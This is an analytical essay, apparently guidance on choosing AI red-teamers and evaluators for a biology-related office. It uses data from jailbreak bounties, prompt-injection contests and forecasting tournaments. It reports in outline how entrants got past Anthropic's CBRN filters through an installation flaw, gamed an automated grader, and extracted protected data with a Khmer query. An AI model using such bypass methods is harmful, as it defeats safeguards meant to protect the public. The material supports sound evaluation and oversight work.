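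About 800 people applied. The form asked about their experience and included open-ended questions, and an AI model, Claude 3 Opus, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, nearly all through this process. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and a survey that entrants spent about 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), but warn that this may be too high because it relies partly on self-reports.

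Entrants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on the number of questions answered, and usually allowed one retry after feedback. It received 113 reports and paid out $95,000. No report answered all ten questions. One seemed to, but it relied on a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the filters, which let a little text through after they had flagged it. The filters refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made them far too strict for a commercial product.

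The application scores could be a cheap way to screen red-teamers, but only 45% of those invited became active. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) reports that 217 of 504 registrants (43%) were active in an AI hacking contest. The two projects define "active" differently, so the comparison is weak, but it gives no sign that scoring applicants for effort led to more effort. The ethics score is even weaker evidence, because applicants can guess what a company hopes to read. Anthropic could learn more by comparing each person's scores with what they later did on the platform.

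### What a leaderboard measures

Most leaderboards count successful attacks, so a person's rank depends heavily on how many attempts they make. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, and that about 3% of all attempts succeeded. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about 30 successes, while an equally good red-teamer who made only 100 would have about three.

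Luck matters too, especially for people who made few attempts. If 100 people of identical skill each made 100 attempts with that 3% chance, about one in six would finish with one success or none, and about one in ten with six or more. The organisers also judged each attack only once. When they reran a sample of the winning attacks on the same models, many failed, and even on some of the most robust models only around half or somewhat more worked again. A selector comparing two candidates should therefore rerun their attacks several times before comparing totals. Results from several rounds are better still, but they are part of a candidate's track record.

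The 2025 agent challenge's scores did not distinguish between its top entrants. Gray Swan later hired one of them, Kameron, as a red-team engineer. Kameron's profile there lists 924 distinct breaks, "tied for first, placed fourth by speed". The challenge had 22 models and 44 scenarios, and 924 is 21 times 44, so the leaders had probably broken almost everything available and could be ranked only by speed. Speed matters little to an office that gives its evaluators three weeks. The hacking contest in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* also left many entrants tied at the top and bottom. A majority of registrants solved nothing, while a third of the active entrants solved all 11 tasks.

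Even on hard tasks, Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. They also found five families of attacks that worked on many models and scenarios with hardly any change, and four of these families each came from a single person. Selectors most want to find the people who devise such attacks, but counting successes is a poor way to find them, because someone with one widely applicable attack can have the same total as someone with many narrow ones.

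Skill in one kind of contest may not carry over to another. The approaches that worked best against agents writing code were mostly different from those that worked against agents using other tools or operating a computer screen. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, held in late 2025, also required ordinary hacking skills. Results can depend on language too. IMDA (2026), the government body that reported on Singapore's 2026 challenge, compared attempts to get protected information out of a model. An attempt in English took more than an hour and 58 techniques, while a simple question in Khmer worked at once. A ranking of people who worked only in English would not show who could have found the weakness in Khmer.

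Some contest winners rely partly on software. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai won a three-month contest on HackerOne, a bounty platform, with the help of open-weight AI models. That is a good reason to hire Tenzai if it can use the same tools on the job. But a candidate who relied on an outside AI service may do much worse in an office that forbids sending its material to such services.

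Entrants and organisers can also disagree about what counts as a success. Anthropic's automated grader compared each answer with a list of points that a full answer would contain. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited this grading method, with text that matched the list but was of little practical use to an attacker. Those entrants showed a red-teamer's skill at finding the weakest part of a system, but here that part was the scoring. A selector should read a few of a candidate's successes, or pay someone to, before trusting the total score.

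Hidden targets help against people who tune their work to the scoreboard. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a contest to build agents, not attack them, that scored entries both publicly and on hidden cases. The public and hidden results agreed poorly in one of its two tracks.

### What a leaderboard leaves out

In most contests the organiser decides in advance what counts as harmful, so entrants don't need to judge severity. An evaluator has to notice dangers that nobody listed and judge whether they matter. Bounties that pay by severity come closer to testing this, but at 0DIN the company's own researchers review each submission, so the payment reflects their judgement more than the finder's. A selector can test candidates' judgement by asking them to rank a few findings by seriousness and explain the order.

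Leaderboards also record almost nothing about null findings. Someone who attacked a model carefully for 40 hours and concluded that it had held up scores zero, the same as someone who never logged in. Because organisers pay for successes, entrants have no reason to write up failures, but the biology office will need that kind of report if its model turns out to be safe. It could ask finalists for a page on an attack that failed, covering what they tried, for how long, and what they would have tried next. The office could then check a candidate's honesty, which is rarely possible, by comparing the hours they report with the hours in the contest platform's logs.

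False alarms are easier to trace than null findings because bounty organisers have to process each false alarm. Of the 113 reports to Anthropic, reviewers marked 17 as not applicable and dropped another nine for attacking the wrong subject. With a candidate's permission, a selector could ask a bounty platform how many of the candidate's reports it rejected.

Contests can also reward restraint. According to Gray Swan, the 2025 agent challenge included prizes for flagging cases where a model refused a harmless request. But open contests are a weak test of discretion, since they tend to make their winners more visible. ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes prize-winning teams presenting their work at a symposium. A good presentation is useful evidence that a red-teamer can explain a finding, but not that they can keep it confidential.

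### What a null finding is worth

A red-teamer's hit rate determines how much their null finding should reassure anyone. Suppose that 30 of every 100 systems like the one under test have a serious flaw. A red-teamer with a 70% hit rate finds 21 of the 30 and misses nine. If they never report a flaw that isn't there, they return 79 clean reports, nine on flawed systems and 70 on sound ones. So after a clean report the chance of a flaw is 9 in 79, or about 11%. A red-teamer with a 20% hit rate misses 24 flawed systems and returns 94 clean reports, which leaves a chance of 24 in 94, about 26%. The general formula is

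chance of a flaw after a null finding = p(1 − h) / (p(1 − h) + 1 − p)

where p is the chance beforehand and h is the hit rate.

| Hit rate | Flawed systems missed, out of 30 | Clean reports, out of 100 | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| 20% | 24 | 94 | 26% |
| 50% | 15 | 85 | 18% |
| 70% | 9 | 79 | 11% |
| 90% | 3 | 73 | 4% |

The top row describes someone who didn't look, or who found the flaw and kept quiet about it. Their report should change nobody's mind.

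The hit rate is hard to measure, but a tester can do it on systems with planted flaws. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a null result can't be weighed without a control like this. Kaur also notes that laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous ability but almost never report how often their testers elicited it.

Contest data can put a rough upper limit on a red-teamer's hit rate, meaning the share of breakable scenarios that they break. Entrants in Dziemian and colleagues' contest together broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, in 13 of 37 scenarios. A person who seriously attempted all 37 and broke it in four had a hit rate of at most 4 in 13, about 31%. Their rate was lower if any of the other 24 scenarios could also have been broken.

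Everybody probably missed some flaws. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red-teamer that OpenAI trained for this kind of attack. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that on a replica of the same contest it broke an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in a small share of them. So many of the scenarios that people failed to break did contain a flaw. These results don't measure any individual's hit rate, since entrants divided their time unevenly between models and scenarios. But a selector who knows nothing else about a red-teamer should probably assume a hit rate nearer 20% than 70%, at least for this kind of attack.

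Counting failed attempts gives a different kind of bound. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n failures in a row, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 failures.

Kaur works out when this is useful. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, a tester needs only 299 prompts to have more than a 95% chance of seeing one. If the rate is one in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956, and the largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. Clean results can still be strong evidence about common failures. For example, 520 clean answers in a row are about 14 times as likely from a model that fails on 0.5% of prompts as from one that fails on 1%. If both rates are ten times lower, the same result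 is only about 1.3 times as likely from the better model, which is very weak evidence.

The 3/n bound doesn't apply to a single red-teamer's attempts, because it requires attempts to be independent. Kaur counts an expert's 100 attempts, each adapted to the last reply, as one trial. By the exact version of the bound, one failed campaign shows only, with 95% confidence, that another such campaign has less than a 95% chance of succeeding. Ten failed campaigns by different people working separately lower that limit to about 26%.

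Anthropic's bounty had 183 active entrants. If each counts as one independent trial, no more than about 1.6% of similar people would have found a universal jailbreak with similar effort. That is a good result for a safeguard, but if 10,000 such people tried, as many as 160 might succeed, and any one of them could publish the method. In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a newer version of its filters online for a week. A few people got through every level, one of them with a method the company accepted as universal.

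A high hit rate is not enough if the red-teamer would also "break" a sound system. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. If the chance of a flaw starts at the same 30%, a failed attack lowers it only to about 22%. If the procedure succeeded against just 10% of acceptable models, a failed attack would lower the chance to under 5%. Loose scoring can cause high success rates against acceptable models, because a judge who counts harmless text as a success will find successes against sound systems too. A candidate's false alarm rate therefore matters to a selector even when the candidate reports finding nothing.

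### Who enters, and who stays away

Open contests find people recruiters would have missed. The best red-teamer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. But Kahn reports that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thinks fewer people are now able and willing to do it. Fredrikson still expects an undergraduate from a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the redesigned platform includes beginners' challenges and training certificates.

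The size of a contest's community can be a misleading guide to how many effective red-teamers the contest will attract. Gray Swan (2026) reported a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers in December 2026, but the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed had 464 entrants, and far fewer produced most of the successful attacks.

Low and uncertain pay keeps some people out. Only 161 people won cash in the 2025 agent challenge, roughly one entrant in twelve. Anthropic's $95,000 comes to about $20 per estimated hour, and it went to people whose reports scored. Students and enthusiasts may accept those odds, but an experienced virologist with a laboratory to run has little reason to. Payment rules can matter too. For one 2025 contest, Gray Swan paid out only winnings above $100, rolled smaller sums over to later contests, and used a payment service that doesn't operate in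 every country. So the office should treat contest entrants as people who had the time and liked the game, and look elsewhere for some of its candidates.

### Dangerous subjects

Open contests may be missing from the areas where selectors most need good red-teamers, because nobody can responsibly publish questions about making a biological weapon and invite the world to extract the answers. Organisers have found partial ways round this. Sharma and colleagues drew their ten questions from dangerous fields but chose ones whose answers were not themselves hazardous. Croft's *Inside the Dangerous Reasoning Challenge* describes an open Gray Swan contest in 2025 that included biology and cyberattack scenarios.

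Stand-in questions work fairly well for testing whether someone can get past a safeguard, since the attacker's problem is much the same whether or not the answer is harmful. They don't test whether the red-teamer can tell a useful answer from a useless one, so in the biology office, the red-teamer should obtain the output and a virologist who has passed the known-answer exam should judge it.

Contests can also be private. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, asked for one universal jailbreak that would get answers to five biology questions. It included both trusted red-teamers from an existing list and new applicants, and a non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private, and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Gray Swan also runs private contests for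 AI companies, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements.

This secrecy protects the subject, but it stops the bounty from working as a public test. Outsiders can see the size of the reward, but not how many people tried for it, how hard they worked or whether anyone won. If a candidate says they did well in a private bounty, the office has to take it on trust unless the company will confirm it.

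The office can use both. It can take names from open contests, test those people on a harmless stand-in for its model, and start security clearance only for the few who do well. Clearance is slow, so the skill of each red-teamer matters more than how many there are. If five red-teamers with 20% hit rates found nothing, a 30% chance of a flaw would fall to about 12%, even if their misses were independent. If one red-teamer with a 70% hit rate found nothing, it would fall to about 11%, and the office would have to clear only one person.

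## Read a track record

The biology office can learn little about an assessment organisation's conclusions from exams and contests, but it can look up the organisation's past conclusions and see what happened next. It can do the same for anyone else on its list who has judged AI systems for some years.

### What makes a record usable

A record is worth scoring if the evaluator stated each judgement before anyone knew the outcome, if the list is complete, and if someone else determined what the outcomes were. Few records meet all three conditions.

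A judgement stated in advance also has to be precise enough to turn out wrong. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, recount how US military chiefs in 1961 put the odds of success at the Bay of Pigs, an invasion of Cuba, at roughly 30%. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better odds. An AI evaluator's description of a risk as "low" is open to the same misreading. An outsider can sometimes make a vague forecast testable by defining its terms before the outcome is known. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* did this for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. It defined "powerful AI" tightly enough for the forecast to fail, and put the chance of such AI arriving by then at around 6%.

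An incomplete list can make a mediocre evaluator look good. An evaluator who is right 60% of the time and makes 30 judgements will get about 18 right and 12 wrong. If they leave out half of the misses, they can show 18 out of 24, or 75%. The annual State of AI Report avoids this by listing all 78 of its public forecasts. Of the 69 it has graded, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

Selective reporting can also happen without anyone hiding anything. If 200 people guess at five yes/no questions, about six will get all five right, and a selector is likely to hear only about those six.

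People who grade their own forecasts can choose how to calculate the score. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the group's own scenario of fast AI development and found that real progress was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is an average over categories of prediction, while the average of the individual predictions is 75% and their median is 84%. The group published all three figures, but a less scrupulous grader could have published only the highest.

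It is better for someone other than the forecaster to settle forecasts, though this has problems too. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, registered forecasts for 2025 in a public survey, and the survey's organisers settled the answers. Some questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI dropped one of the rating categories, persuasion, so the organisers could not settle the question about it.

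### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score. For yes/no questions, this is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Some authors add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. Mellers and colleagues define the score that way, but their worked example gives the undoubled score, 0.16, for a 60% forecast that came true. Anyone comparing two published scores should first check which version each uses.

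The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 70% chance that outsiders will break a safeguard. If they say 70%, they can expect a score of 0.21. Rounding up to 100% gives an expected score of 0.30, and hedging at 50% gives 0.25.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) names two parts of the score, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

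Three hypothetical evaluators each forecast, for 20 new models, whether outsiders will break the model's safeguards within a month. Outsiders break the safeguards of 11 models.

| Evaluator | Forecast for ten models, 8 of which outsiders broke | Forecast for the other ten, 3 of which outsiders broke | Well calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 80% | 30% | Yes | 0.185 |
| Vague | 55% | 55% | Yes | 0.248 |
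| Overconfident | 95% | 5% | No | 0.228 |

The vague evaluator is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one model from another. The overconfident evaluator distinguishes between models and scores better, even though it exaggerates. So a selector learns little from a forecaster's claim to be well calibrated unless the forecasts also vary with the outcomes.

An evaluator can score well on easy questions without any skill. One who gives each of 50 models a 2% chance of contributing to a disaster, and sees no disaster, has a Brier score of 0.0004. Someone who had never looked at the models could have done as well. A selector should therefore compute the score that a simple rule, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue", would have earned on the same questions, and give credit only for any improvement on that score.

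### Why short records mislead

Suppose the office believes that evaluators get a certain kind of yes/no judgement right 60% of the time on average, with most of them between about 50% and 70%. A Beta(12, 8) distribution expresses this belief. It treats the office as though it had already watched each evaluator make 20 judgements and get 12 right. The office then adds the evaluator's real record:

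estimated accuracy = (12 + judgements right) / (20 + judgements made)

| Record | Raw accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 100% | 65% |
| 9 out of 10 | 90% | 70% |
| 18 out of 20 | 90% | 75% |
| 80 out of 100 | 80% | 77% |
| 90 out of 100 | 90% | 85% |

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves each raw figure towards the average, with the largest adjustments for short records. The evaluator with 80 out of 100 then ranks above the one with 9 out of 10.

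That ranking depends on how much evaluators differ from each other. If they vary widely, the office might use Beta(3, 2), which has the same 60% average but counts as only five earlier judgements. This gives estimates of 80% for the short record and 79% for the long one. Raw scores tend to exaggerate the differences between evaluators because some of the spread in short records is luck. An office that judges the spread by eye will therefore probably shrink the estimates too little towards the average.

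Regression to the mean is the same effect seen over time. If 100 evaluators drawn from the Beta(12, 8) distribution each make ten judgements, about eight of them will get nine or ten right. In their next ten judgements, those eight will average about seven right. Their ability hasn't changed, but the first round selected evaluators who were both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over. An office that hires evaluators because of one excellent year should expect their next year to be less good.

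Related judgements provide less evidence than their number suggests. Ten correct forecasts that all rest on the assumption that AI progress will continue at its old pace are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Related seed questions cause the same problem in Cooke's method.

### Evidence that skill lasts

The best evidence that forecasting skill persists comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. University teams gave probabilities for geopolitical events, such as the outcome of Russia's 2012 presidential election. The Good Judgment Project won every year, using over a million forecasts on more than 500 events from thousands of volunteers. At the end of each year, it put the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together.

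Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters stayed highly accurate year after year, across hundreds of questions. If luck had put them at the top, they should have dropped back the next year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with about 2% expected by chance. Across all the volunteers, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next. AI Impacts also reports that the best superforecaster scored 0.14 in the second year on the doubled version of the Brier score, where lower is better, while guessing evenly would have scored 0.53.

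Mellers and colleagues say the superforecasters defied regression to the mean, while AI Impacts notes that there was some. Both can be right, because a group's average can hold up while three in ten of its members fall out of the top 2%. The project also gave the superforecasters excellent teammates, which it counts as a separate cause of its success. Some of their continued success may therefore be due to their teams, so a red-teamer who did very well in a strong group may do less well alone. For a single forecaster, the better guide is the correlation of 0.65, which implies that a person should keep about two-thirds of their lead over the average the next year.

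The project's most famous result also came partly from how it combined forecasts. According to AI Impacts, its combined forecasts beat an internal market of intelligence analysts, who had classified information, by 25–30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* first credited superforecasters for the project's performance, but a later revision credited the project's best method of combining forecasts instead. This is a reason to hire several good evaluators and merge their estimates, but it is weaker evidence that any one superforecaster would beat any one expert.

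Two of the tournament's lessons apply to evaluators. Frequent updating of forecasts predicted accuracy better than any other behaviour. Superforecasters' accuracy also fell significantly when researchers rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, so an office that asks its evaluators for "low", "medium" or "high" loses information that the best of them can supply.

It is less certain how far this extends beyond geopolitics. Most of the questions had answers within a year, and in Tetlock's earlier research, the accuracy of expert predictions had fallen towards chance by five years out.

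### How superforecasters did on AI

A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The two groups were about equally accurate on those 38, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups was not statistically significant.

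Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did worse. The figures below are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

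A smaller experiment found the same weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

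So the title of superforecaster, which people earned on questions about elections and treaties, is a poor reason to trust their judgement of AI. AI Impacts lists past performance "in the same broad domain" first among the factors associated with good forecasting, and these results suggest that selectors should take "same domain" literally.

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, expert or not, also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

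The institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones, so their track records can't be used to settle the dispute over long-run risk. Short-run skill may still help with long-run questions, but nobody can check this yet because nobody knows which long-run estimates are right.

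A later survey, closer to the office's own problem, shows that forecasters can predict test scores well and still be wrong about biology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, most with some experience in AI, on their forecasts for 2025. Their median forecasts for several test scores were close, but the median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI raised it. Many had doubted that models would give real help to non-experts.

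### Passing a test without knowing anything

Even a long record with a good score can mislead in principle. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a person who knows nothing about the weather can make rain forecasts that are well calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

One method, which Foster published a year later, works roughly as follows. The forecaster uses a fixed list of probabilities, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a tally of how often it rained after each. If it has rained on more than 30% of the days when they said 30%, then 30% has been too low. A forecast of 0% can never have been too high, and 100% can never have been too low. So the list must contain either a probability that has been exactly right, which the forecaster can use again, or two neighbours of which the lower has been too low and the upper too high. The forecaster picks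 one of those two at random, in proportions set by the tallies. If it rains, the error grows if they picked the lower one and shrinks if they picked the upper one, and a dry day does the reverse. The right proportions make the expected effects cancel. Over time the errors become small compared with the number of forecasts, even though the forecaster uses no information about the weather except the tallies.

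In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the idea beyond calibration. He showed that if a test examines a fixed number of forecasts and reliably passes people who know the true probabilities, somebody who knows nothing about those probabilities can pass it just as reliably.

The reasoning resembles a game in which an opponent sets the true probabilities and the forecaster tries to pass the test. A forecaster who saw the opponent's choice first could pass by repeating those probabilities, since the test is very likely to pass anyone who reports the true ones. The minimax theorem in game theory shows that a player who may choose at random can do as well without seeing the opponent's choice. So some random mixture of forecasts passes with the same high probability whatever the truth is. The forecaster needs to know the test to find this mixture, but doesn't need to know anything about the subject.

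A strict limit on the Brier score avoids the theorem only by failing real experts. Someone who knows that a coin is fair will always score 0.25 on it, so a tester who requires 0.20 or lower will reject them. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) lists other ways to avoid the theorem that theorists have proposed, such as restricting the kinds of process that might produce the outcomes, or assuming that the impostor has limited computing power.

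Probably no AI evaluator has ever cheated this way, and with a dozen judgements on record, luck is a much bigger worry. The vague evaluator in the table above is a more ordinary case of the same problem. They just repeated the base rate, and they would have passed a calibration test.

In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) study whether payment could separate experts from impostors. If expertise means already knowing the probabilities, any contract that every expert would accept, every impostor would accept too. But a contract can separate them if expertise means being able to find things out. Their contract pays a fee, asks the candidate to name the outcome they consider least likely, and fines them if it happens.

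Suppose there are two possible outcomes, the fee is $380 and the fine is $800. An impostor who thinks the outcomes equally likely expects to pay $400 in fines and turns the contract down. An expert with the same opinion can run a pilot study for $50 which, in Whitmeyer and Zhang's example, cuts the chance of a fine from one half to three-eighths. The expert then expects to pay $300 in fines and $50 for the study, and to keep $30. But an impostor who is wrongly convinced that one outcome is 75% likely will still sign. This and the tournament's finding about frequent updating both suggest that the office should consider how candidates respond to new evidence.

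### Comparing several experts

Knowledge is harder to fake when someone who has it is answering the same questions. In 2008 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed a test that compares two experts. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes it as based on the likelihood ratio. The test multiplies together the probabilities each expert gave to what happened, then divides one expert's product by the other's. If one expert knows the true probabilities, the ratio will tend to move in that expert's favour as answers come in, unless the other expert's forecasts are nearly the same.

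On the 20 invented models above, the informed evaluator's product is about 14 times the vague evaluator's, although both have perfect calibration. The overconfident evaluator has the smallest product, because a confident mistake shrinks it severely. An office that mainly fears an evaluator confidently calling an unsafe model safe might prefer this ranking to the Brier score's.

The same calculation on the four AI questions from 2022 gives the domain experts a product about 65 times the superforecasters'. That ratio overstates the evidence in the experts' favour, because all four answers depended largely on how fast language models improved, so one surprise affected them all.

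In Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's cross-calibration test, also from 2008, the tester takes the occasions on which, for example, one expert said 70% and another said 40%, and checks how often the event happened. An expert who knows the true probabilities will match the frequency in every such group, and so will pass whatever the others forecast. When such an expert is present, an ignorant one can pass only in what theorists call a topologically "small" set of possible worlds.

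Comparing experts only partly solves the problem, because at least one of them has to know something. If none of them does, the likelihood ratio will still favour whoever was luckiest or least wrong. Candidates can also perform as well as a respected organisation indefinitely by waiting to see its forecasts and repeating them, so all candidates should submit their answers at the same time.

### The records of AI evaluators

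METR publishes more than most evaluators, so it is the best case to try. Its *Evaluation reports* page lists 11 reports from September 2024 to November 2025, eight of them done in partnership with developers. If each report contained one judgement that later events could prove right or wrong, and all 11 judgements proved right, the Beta(12, 8) formula would estimate METR's accuracy at 74%. That is only 14 percentage points above the starting assumption, and METR's real position is less favourable.

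The last report on the list, on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, contains two judgements with dates. Both rest on METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR put this model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. It projected that, without major breakthroughs, the time horizon of OpenAI's models would in the worst case reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It also judged that over the following six months OpenAI's systems were unlikely to make AI research more than ten times faster and very unlikely to be able to survive and spread on their own.

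Those six months ended in May 2026, and neither event seems to have happened. Even the doubled pace that METR reported at Anthropic in October, on a different measure, was far below tenfold. METR was probably right, but it gets little credit because "nothing drastic will happen" would have been right too. It also gave no probabilities. Its Brier score would be 0.01 if "unlikely" meant 10% and 0.09 if it meant 30%.

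The projection of 13 hours 25 minutes is a specific number, but no neutral party judges it, because METR takes the measurements itself. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the new set of tasks METR adopted in January, two months after the projection. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that METR corrected a calculation error in March, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The page also links to METR's data and code, so outsiders can at least redo the calculations.

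The highest figure METR had announced by February was about 12 hours, for a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result fits a ceiling of 13 hours 25 minutes but also fits a wide range of other ceilings.

METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and the communications and legal teams of its client, OpenAI, had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, but a reader still can't tell whether it includes every judgement METR made about the model.

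Individual records can be easier to score. Cotra came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey. Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Cotra writes, published the misses along with the hits, including a forecast of about $17 billion for AI companies' revenue, which turned out to be about $30.5 billion. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Within weeks, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) on the blog, Cotra called the forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative" and guessed at over 100 hours. A good forecaster ought to correct forecasts like this, but the correction also shows that third place in one year is limited evidence of how well someone will forecast the next. If METR can't measure reliably above 16 hours, though, nobody may be able to say how wrong the 24-hour forecast was.

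A panel of experts and superforecasters had similar trouble this spring. They forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of 2026, at a stricter standard of 80% success, and their medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The forecasts will almost certainly be too low.

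Very few published judgements by AI evaluators from 2025 and 2026 can therefore be scored. METR's two from November 2025 are among the clearest, and neither gives a clean result. Its view on bottlenecks at Anthropic can't be settled until late 2027. The surveys have better data, but they test people on the general pace of AI progress, while an evaluator has to judge a particular system.

The office could create its own track record for the candidates by giving them all the same 20 questions, asking for probabilities by the same deadline, and having someone outside the contest settle the answers. It could ask whether anyone will publish a working way round this model's safeguards within 90 days of release, or whether a second panel of virologists, working separately, will agree that a given piece of the model's advice would work. Candidates can seal their predictions where the questions are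 sensitive. They could also answer some of the monthly questions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so that the office could compare them with AI experts and superforecasters. A few months later, the office would have 20 settled judgements for each candidate, more than it could find in the published reports of most assessment organisations.

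## Judge reputation and credentials

Very few AI evaluators have 20 settled judgements that a selector could score, so most selectors start with evaluators they have heard of or a list of qualifications. A good reputation can be useful even to a selector who knows nothing about the evaluator's past work, because the evaluator could lose it if a false report came to light.

### When a good name keeps an evaluator honest

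An evaluator who cares only about money will report honestly if

gain from a slanted report < chance that the slant comes to light × value of the name

Suppose a slanted report would earn an evaluator an extra $200,000, and exposure would destroy a reputation worth $1 million in future work. Slanting the report is then profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 20%. The chance is probably higher than that for a fabricated jailbreak. For a slanted null finding in biology it may be nearer 1%, and the reputation would have to be worth $20 million to deter the evaluator.

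Reputation keeps evaluators honest only if their errors come to light, clients come back, and a good name is worth more to them than the gain from one dishonest report. All three conditions are doubtful for a credence good.

A flaw that an evaluator missed becomes known only if someone else finds it. Even then, the evaluator can say that the company changed the model after the test or didn't give enough access to find the flaw, and outsiders can rarely tell whether that is true.

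An evaluator's repeat client is usually the AI company, which can see whether a report was punctual, discreet and convenient. Most of the people a wrong report would harm are not clients, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. Slanting reports in the company's favour can even improve an evaluator's reputation with it. Credit-rating agencies have the same problem because bond issuers pay them.

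An evaluator with two large clients has less to lose by favouring one of them than an evaluator with a dozen clients, which would be risking all of them to please one. A staff member who hopes for a job at one of the two large clients may have even less to lose.

A firm's incentive to invest in quality also depends on how customers learn about it. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which customers can't see quality directly. If customers learn only from the firm's successes, a firm with an excellent reputation stops investing, because one more success would add little. If they learn only from failures, a firm with a good reputation invests to avoid one, while a firm with a poor reputation stops investing. If what they learn is unrelated to quality, no firm invests.

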